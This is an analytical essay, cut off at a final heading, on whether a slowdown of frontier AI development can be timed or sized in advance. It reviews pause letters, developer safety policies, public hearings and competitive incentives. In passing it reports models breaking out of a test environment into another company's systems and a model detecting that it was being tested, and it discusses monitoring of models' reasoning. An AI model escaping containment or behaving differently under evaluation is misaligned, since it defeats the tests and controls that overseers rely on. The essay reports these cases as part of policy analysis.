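# Can a slowdown of frontier AI be timed or sized in advance?

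## What would it mean to time or size a slowdown in advance?

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Only a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of these companies' own senior researchers and executives now think the work may at some point have to slow down so that safety research, security and government oversight can keep up. A slowdown here means any deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier models gain capability. A pause is a slowdown in which some stated activity, such as training or release, stops completely for a time.

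These people have mostly not said when a slowdown should begin or how large it should be. This leaves open whether regulators can decide its timing (when it begins) and size (how deep it goes and how long it lasts) before the need arises, or whether somebody has to make those judgments when it does.

A slowdown would apply to the making of the next model, which happens in stages, and not to the chatbots people already use. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using today's models exactly as before.

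### Where in a model's life a slowdown acts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a frontier model, the developer runs a very large body of text, code and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the network step by step until it predicts that data well. This gives the model its general knowledge. Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Employees then start to use the model internally, partly to write code and run experiments for the next model. Release gives access to outsiders, sometimes only to selected customers at first. The order is not strict, and a company can sell one model while it pretrains another.

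A delay to pretraining is nearly invisible from outside the company. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to the company statement that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), objects that Anthropic kept shipping products during the delay and that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The objection is fair, but a pretraining delay affects the next generation of models, months later, so products shipping in November don't show that the delay had no effect.

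Delaying reinforcement learning takes effect sooner, because the pretrained model already exists and the delay only postpones what the model will learn to do with its knowledge. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI delayed its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The company still has the pretrained model, though, so the postponed capability may arrive quickly once the run goes ahead.

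A limit on internal use restricts how developers use each model to help make the next, without restricting training or sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). During that period, customers could already be using a model for their own work while its developer's researchers were still barred from using it to train the next one.

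Holding back a model's release protects the public from its misuse, but the model still exists. US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from customers for several weeks in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Thieves can copy an unreleased model, and unless a rule also covers internal use, its developer can keep using it for research, perhaps on chips that customers would otherwise have used. Delaying every release for a year could therefore leave the pace of frontier development much as it was.

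### When to start, how deep, how long, and what ends it

A pause involves at least four decisions, and people who agree on one can disagree widely about the others. Public debate tends to treat a pause as a single thing that people are for or against.

Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland both want AI development to go more slowly, but they differ on when to start, how deep to go and very probably how long to last. Knowing only that both support a slowdown therefore gives a legislator almost no guidance on what to write into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down enough to steer safely but calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to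 Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The best-known proposal of this kind, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), is unusually complete. It called for an immediate halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, while all other AI work could continue. The letter was vaguer about what should end the pause. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter did not require those protocols to exist before training resumed.

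A later statement from the Future of Life Institute, in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at practically all mental work) until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. This is a restart condition, meaning something that must be shown before a slowdown ends. The statement sets no length, so the ban might last two years or forever.

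A shallow slowdown can also lose as much progress as a deep one if it lasts longer. Halving the pace for a year loses six months of progress at the old rate, the same as stopping completely for six months. A rule that sets only the length of a slowdown therefore doesn't determine its size.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, lists what a credible pause must specify: "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The list omits depth but usefully adds an adjudicator, because somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and the companies whose work would stop are poorly placed to do so.

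### Dates, conditions and procedures

Each of the four decisions can go into a rule as a date, a condition, or a procedure that gives someone the power to decide.

The 2023 letter defined its pause by date. Six months from its publication on 22 March ran to 22 September, regardless of what models could do by then. A rule like this has the great advantage that anyone can tell when it starts and stops applying, but its dates are not tied to the danger.

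A condition ties the slowdown to something observable. 80,000 Hours describes safety checkpoints that work this way. Once a model becomes extremely good at hacking, for example, or can work competently on its own for very long stretches, its developer may not make it more powerful until the developer proves it can keep the model under control. A threshold is a condition set as a value on some measurement, and a trigger is a threshold or event that starts a slowdown. The advantage of checkpoints is that the delay lasts as long as the problem does. But they depend on reliable tests, and in safety tests Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested.

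A procedural rule sets who decides and what powers they have, but leaves the timing open. One example is Amodei's proposal, also reported by The Business Times, that the US government should be able to temporarily halt the development of an advanced system. A legislature can pass such a rule without knowing anything about when a halt will be necessary. That hard judgement is left to an official, who may have to make it in a hurry.

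Actual proposals mix these approaches. The 60-to-90-day waiting period begins on a condition (a developer has a new model), ends after a set number of days, and requires almost no judgement in between. Whether a slowdown can be timed in advance therefore has no single answer. A legislator who cannot name a date may still be able to name a convincing condition or, failing that, the person who decides.

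### Why self-improving AI makes timing urgent

Regulators can usually wait until a danger is plain before acting. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that do the same in turn, might remove that option. It is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable. But AI was already doing part of the work. The company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still chose the problems, and Anthropic warned that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

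Suppose a test gives a warning when a dangerous capability is twelve months of research away at the present pace. If AI then makes research three times as fast, the capability arrives in four months. A law that takes nine months to pass would have been in time at the old pace but now comes five months too late. A milder acceleration may already be happening. Anthropic put the doubling time for the length of task that models can reliably complete at about four months, down from seven, so a level three doublings away is now 12 months off instead of 21. Task length is a rough proxy for danger, but its faster growth still matters for how much time a warning leaves.

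How far could the interval shrink? A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, gives a limit. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times as fast, the whole process goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 80%, even infinitely fast AI makes research only five times faster, because people still do the remaining fifth at their old speed. Anthropic says that it has run into this already, with human code review as the new bottleneck. The same formula has a less comforting side. At 90% the ceiling is ten, and at 95% it is twenty, so the last few steps of automation matter far more than the early ones and a long stretch of modest speed-up is weak evidence that things will stay modest. (The percentages are illustrative: 80% of code is not 80% of research.) Once people do none of the work, what sets the pace is mainly the supply of computing power.

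It is unclear whether things will go that far. Anthropic thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do more and more of the work while people kept setting its direction, but it could not rule out that progress would stall. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found reactions in the field ranging from sceptical to bullish. Even a fair chance of a much shorter interval makes it riskier for a regulator to wait for the warning.

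Automation also makes it riskier for a company to pause alone. 80,000 Hours argue that if one company pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month on it. If a rival's AI did all of its research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause could set the company back several months relative to that rival. So as research is automated, companies have more reason to want a joint slowdown but less reason to start one themselves.

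### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

People have argued about the timing of a pause for as long as they have demanded one. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now." The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no industry-wide pause followed.

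By 2026 the demand had changed form and now came from inside the companies. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the *option* to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to use that option if the other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic "urging an industrywide pause", which leaves out the conditions.

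The same thing happened on a larger scale the next month. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It argues that society may need the option to slow down, but that competition keeps each company and country from doing so alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI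 development".

The request doesn't specify a start, depth, length or restart condition for a slowdown, or who would decide on them. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, nonetheless reported that the staff had urged the government to slow development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly reported on the first day that the letter didn't call for a stop or ask anyone to slow down now.

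The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. A copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total was 1,386. In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that nearly 10% of Anthropic, a little over 3% of OpenAI and about 2% of Google DeepMind had signed. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The signatories are a small minority of the workforce but a much larger share of its best-known people. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement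 as companies.

The signatories agree on less than the headlines suggested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race down. His colleague Dean Ball also signed, but said he did not know "whether or when" slower development would be necessary, only that there should be a plan for how to do it. thezvi considers this the letter's strength, since people could sign without agreeing that the time had come. The same post reproduces criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the phrase "may need" was evasive. Both are probably right, because a letter that named a trigger would have had far fewer signatures. OpenAI's own endorsement placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which is very close to the company's position before the 2023 letter.

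## What have developers said about when they would slow down?

OpenAI's "at some point in the future" is vaguer than what the leading developers had already put in writing. From 2023 onwards they published safety policies that made further development depend on conditions, a few of which would have required a company to stop. In 2026 their executives talked about slowing down far more than before, but mostly in looser terms than those policies. When it comes to timing, some say they cannot estimate the risk, some name a condition without a number, some name a number, and one company has withdrawn a condition it had set earlier.

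### The written policies, and the one Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic was the first developer to say when it would slow down, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous their capabilities were, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. If tests showed that a model had reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models until they were. The policy set no dates, but it specified the kind of evidence that was supposed to make the company pause. In 2023 Anthropic described only the next level, the third, and left the fourth for later.

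OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published that December, graded models from low to critical in several areas of risk, such as cybersecurity. It barred OpenAI from developing a model further if the model's risk remained critical even with safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 described "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. It was less strict than OpenAI's framework, because holding back development or deployment was only one possible response if a model reached such a level before safeguards were ready.

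At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies, including all of these, made governments a stronger promise. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. On paper, these thresholds determine when a developer would stop, but each company chose its own, and most were descriptions in words, such as giving real help to a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon. The company's own employees still had to judge whether a given model fitted the description.

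In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead built the new policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

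After this change, an outsider would need to know more to predict a pause. Anthropic's own test results were enough to trigger one under the 2023 policy, but under the new policy a pause also depends on how close its rivals are, which no test of Anthropic's models can show. In June, the company similarly tied a pause to its rivals, saying it expected to pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did so. A regulator could perhaps write the old condition into law. The new one is much harder to write into law, because a law that binds every developer at once would remove the competitive pressure the condition is about.

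### "I don't know"

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned senior staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. It was considering ten bills on AI, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend even after a subpoena.

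Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe AI might cause. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI began her reply with "I don't know". Dwyer added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She argued instead that developers should not train a model unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called this answer "flippant at best".

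Dwyer is right that if every plausible estimate is far too high, a company can know that it needs better safeguards without knowing which estimate is correct. But if a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, the extremely strong case she requires has to show that the chance is well below 1%, and somebody has to estimate that. She is also describing a test for each new model, while Menin had asked about AI as a whole, so OpenAI could be following its own rule without knowing the overall risk. Without that number, though, nobody outside the company can tell how close OpenAI is to having to stop under the rule.

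The other three companies gave different answers, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Google's Alice Friend said the scientific basis was not yet rigorous enough to put precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta described several layers of safety measures and did not want to be imprecise. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), told the council that Anthropic had worked on quantifying risk for four years and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were.

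Menin concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. Most reports repeated her conclusion, including Stan's *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (2026). It is a reasonable summary for OpenAI, Google and Meta but too strong for Anthropic, because Graham claimed to publish likelihoods for particular threats, though he offered no figure for catastrophe overall.

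Menin also asked the companies whether they would commit not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not picked. According to ABC Color, Dwyer answered that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. This answer relies on OpenAI's own judgement rather than the outside evaluation Menin had asked about. The past delays are some evidence that OpenAI would delay a release again, but a regulator can't predict from them what would cause the next delay.

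None of these witnesses was asked when development should slow down, and being unable to estimate a risk is different from being unable to say when to act on it. A few other statements come closer to the latter. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, did not know "whether or when" slower development would be necessary, but he was speaking for himself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a July essay that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*). He also expected developers to face "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time" (quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). If some problems will only become visible later, nobody can list today all the conditions that should trigger a slowdown.

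In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looked back in *Perplexity and Intelligence* at how the company's models had acquired their strongest abilities in hacking and mathematics as they got better at predicting text. He wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that those abilities would appear at the prediction scores where they did. If a developer cannot predict which abilities will appear at which score, it can hardly say in advance at which score it should stop.

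### Conditions without numbers

OpenAI has named conditions for a slowdown more often than any other developer in these exchanges, and its wording has changed a good deal over three and a half years. In May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world could agree to hold the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", but it did not propose a rate. Such a limit would apply all the time, without needing a trigger.

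By June 2026 the proposal had changed from a standing limit to a slowdown on demand. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep pace. This implies slowing down when these fall behind, but the two men did not explain how anyone would measure the gap.

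Pachocki (2026) was more urgent. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. He also came closer to a date than any of his colleagues, saying he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That phrase is too vague for a statute, but a reader could fairly take it to mean months rather than decades.

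Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, so "as needed" was not an empty phrase. But nothing in Pachocki's essay would have let a reader predict the pause two weeks ahead. The decision rested with the company's own staff. In a post published alongside the essay, OpenAI stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", as Fortune (2026) reported.

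Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Dwyer would later use the same condition in New York. In early November Altman added that human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The word "ultimately" allows a great deal of progress before that constraint applies. The Tribune also cites The Washington Post's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown. Those releases seem inconsistent with the calls, but releasing models already trained is weak evidence of bad faith.

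Pachocki made a more structured proposal in his essay of 22 November. All developers would commit to common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The limits would be levels of capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The milestone is the restart condition, and one example he gave is an alternative to today's monitoring method, in which automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour.

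Pachocki wanted an industry standard that "specifies a first limit on development", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he had set neither a first limit nor a date. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and recent models are below 0.8. In his essay, Pachocki expected that new capabilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not know what they would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this range is an extrapolation and not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt.

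Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They said the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. They conceded that interpreting such standards would always take some judgement.

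Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, listed what was missing from the proposal: where the first limit should be set, who would check that developers respected it, and what would happen to any that did not. Altman did not really dispute this. In a post the same day, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. After that, "society" would have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. He did not say which institution would decide for society, or by when.

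In his July essay, Hassabis had already proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The body would test frontier models and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, summed up that last power as slowing the industry "if needed". Nate Soares complained, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models are dangerous and "no plan for what to do once they are". That is slightly unfair, since the body could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis didn't say what test result would call for one, and a body that had to decide this during a crisis would be under heavy pressure from the companies that fund it.

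Dario Amodei's condition is the most sweeping and the hardest to check. His November essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise to stop altogether. The only OpenAI statement that goes as far is the line that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. But Amodei's promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds. Outsiders cannot observe that, and people who have spent years building a company on a belief are not well placed to notice when the evidence contradicts it.

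Meta and SpaceXAI have said less about when they would slow down. Musk agreed in September that development needed to slow down, according to KSAT. ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns to imply that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. His example shows that a company can hold a model back without waiting for an agreement, but a delay that becomes public only afterwards doesn't help a regulator predict when the next one will start.

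### The numbers that developers have named

Some developers have given numbers, and most of the recent ones come from Amodei's November essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarised on the day the essay appeared.

The largest voluntary slowdown is Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Lotz reports that Amodei considered this a lot of time to give up, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another. Anthropic acted as a precaution, partly to protect its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and would postpone pretraining further if needed. Amodei said explicitly that the delay was not caused by a security incident or any credible concern about one. He described no test result that triggered the delay, and it will end when Anthropic judges that the work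 is done.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, on the ground that it might not have enough of a lead. Nine months later it held back a model, though by Amodei's account its lead was a few months at most. This suggests that neither the promise nor its withdrawal was a good predictor of what the company would do. But this is only one delay, and the company gave up fairly little by it if it needed the time for security work anyway.

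Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that the company regards this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The difference makes sense, because a company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors.

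Hassabis proposed that developers give the standards body access to a model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and that the body update its tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. A 30-day review would affect the model's release but not the developer's internal use of it.

Six weeks, 14 days, 60 to 90 days and 30 days all measure how long something lasts once it has begun. None of them specifies how capable or dangerous a model must be before a slowdown starts. The waiting period comes closest, since a new frontier model triggers it, but every such model does, whether or not it is dangerous. Where developers have described a level of danger, as in the policies of 2023 and 2024, they have mostly done it in words. OpenAI has proposed a scale on which a level could be marked, but it has not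 marked one.

### How far the complaint still holds

Critics say that AI developers want a slowdown but will not say when. They are right about when it would start. Even with every statement above, a regulator could not work out in which month any company would next slow down, or what test score would make it do so. The key phrases, "when needed", "as needed" and "if necessary", leave the decision to somebody's judgement at the time, usually the developer's.

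Developers have recently become more specific about how long a slowdown would last. Until late 2026, they had arguably not committed to a delay of any particular length. Since November, Anthropic has committed to two specific delays, and its chief executive has proposed a third for the whole industry. Two developers have also already slowed down. OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, but neither had published a threshold that would have let outsiders anticipate this.

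People who make this complaint also tend to overlook how much the developers had written down before 2026. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies accepted the principle that a developer should stop when it cannot keep severe risks below a threshold. OpenAI now wants shared thresholds, and wants each developer to demonstrate safeguards before passing one. This is much the same principle with a common scale. Since 2024, there has been no threshold that somebody other than the developer sets and checks.

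## Why do developers avoid naming conditions?

Developers may stay vague because it suits them, but there are at least five other possible explanations. Perhaps nobody knows enough to choose a number. A company that slows alone may fall behind its rivals. A published threshold may tempt people to game it. Companies that agree on a shared threshold may break antitrust law, and a public promise may expose a company to lawsuits or lower its share price.

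Which explanation is right affects what regulators can do. Better tests would help if developers don't know enough to name conditions, and a law that binds everyone would help if they fear their rivals. Neither would do much about a company that simply wants to keep its options open.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge

Anthropic is the most useful case because it named a condition for pausing, later withdrew it, and explained why. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its February post announcing the new policy. Its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

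Anthropic gave biology as an example of this ambiguity. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

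However, Anthropic did act on an ambiguous threshold in May 2025. It switched on its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. (Holden Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, but the post gives his own views.) So a developer can act on an unclear threshold if it treats doubtful cases as though the model had crossed the threshold.

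The precaution was manageable in 2025, but the next one would not have been. The higher levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the research organisation RAND had called the strictest such standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the company slowed down just as much. The evidence was likely to be ambiguous at either level, and the main difference was how burdensome the precautions would be.

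The part of the policy that Anthropic kept also suggests that ignorance was not the main reason. The new version still matches capabilities with the safeguards they require, but now partly as a recommendation to the whole industry. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, and that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If Anthropic had thought nobody could say which safeguards a capability requires, it would have dropped the recommendations too.

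Many critics nonetheless see a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says that Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another argues that the policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because its leaders could change the policy if they no longer thought pausing was a good idea. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

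Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says the company always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that company practice would influence regulation.

Anthropic's promise had some effect, though the critics are right that the company could always rewrite it. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons largely because of pressure from the policy. Those filters needed cooperation from many departments that had other work to do.

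### Pressure on the people who measure

Karnofsky also provides the best evidence that thresholds tempt developers to game them. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause alone, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, which is somewhat reassuring, but people under that kind of pressure are not the best judges of whether they gave in to it.

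Anthropic also had an easier way to game the policy. It had left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, and it admits that it could have defined them to make compliance easy. It decided against this because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

Both temptations arose because Anthropic wrote the thresholds, tested its own models against them, and would have faced the consequences of the result. An outside assessor would remove much of that pressure. Gaming is therefore a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the measuring, but it does little to justify having no threshold.

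### The cost of slowing alone

Anthropic emphasizes competition in its policy document. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

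A game between two firms helps show what this argument does and doesn't explain. Each firm chooses to slow or race. If both slow, each gets 4, because they avoid the worst risks and still have products to sell. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the racer gets an amount *T*. The numbers are invented, but their order matters. In each cell below, firm A's payoff comes first.

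| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| **Firm A races** | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that *T* is 3. A firm whose rival slows does better by slowing too (4 against 3), and a firm whose rival races does better by racing (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither firm gains by cheating on a joint slowdown, but each has to worry that the other will race. If a firm thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Verification, for example by inspectors inside each company, can give firms that much confidence.

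If *T* is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now has the higher payoff whether the rival slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so a firm has no incentive to slow even with proof that its rival has. A penalty on racing has to be above 1 to bring the lone racer's payoff below 4. With a penalty of 1.5, the firms are back in an assurance game, and each still needs some confidence that the other will slow. Only a penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice even against a rival that races.

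Most of the companies' statements fit the first case. Anthropic's June statement about pausing if its rivals verifiably did fits it almost exactly. In September Amodei wrote that voluntary standards would work better with the "verifiability" that permanent evaluators inside each company could provide, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost", as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports. But Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period on every developer, which suggests he doesn't expect verification to be enough for all of them.

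Karnofsky's description is bleaker. He denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, so he probably means that these companies don't want even a joint slowdown. If a firm's payoff were only 1 when both slowed, it would prefer the race. It would then gain nothing from a treaty based on mutual benefit, and someone would have to force it to slow.

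The companies' statements can't show which game they are in. A firm that intends to race would praise joint slowdowns in either game, because persuading its rival to slow would raise its own payoff from 2 to 3 or 5.

OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November were both unilateral, although slowing alone is the worst outcome in both versions of the game. Presumably the game's payoffs describe a long or open-ended slowdown, and a delay of a few weeks harms a company much less. Amodei made a similar point about rival countries, saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little advantage. So competition explains why a company won't promise to stop alone for years.

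Competition is a much weaker explanation for why a company won't say where *everyone* should stop. A developer that says "we would stop at this level if all our competitors did" doesn't put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry come fairly close to saying this. Competition can't be why OpenAI has left the first of its proposed industry-wide limits blank.

### Could rivals legally agree on a threshold?

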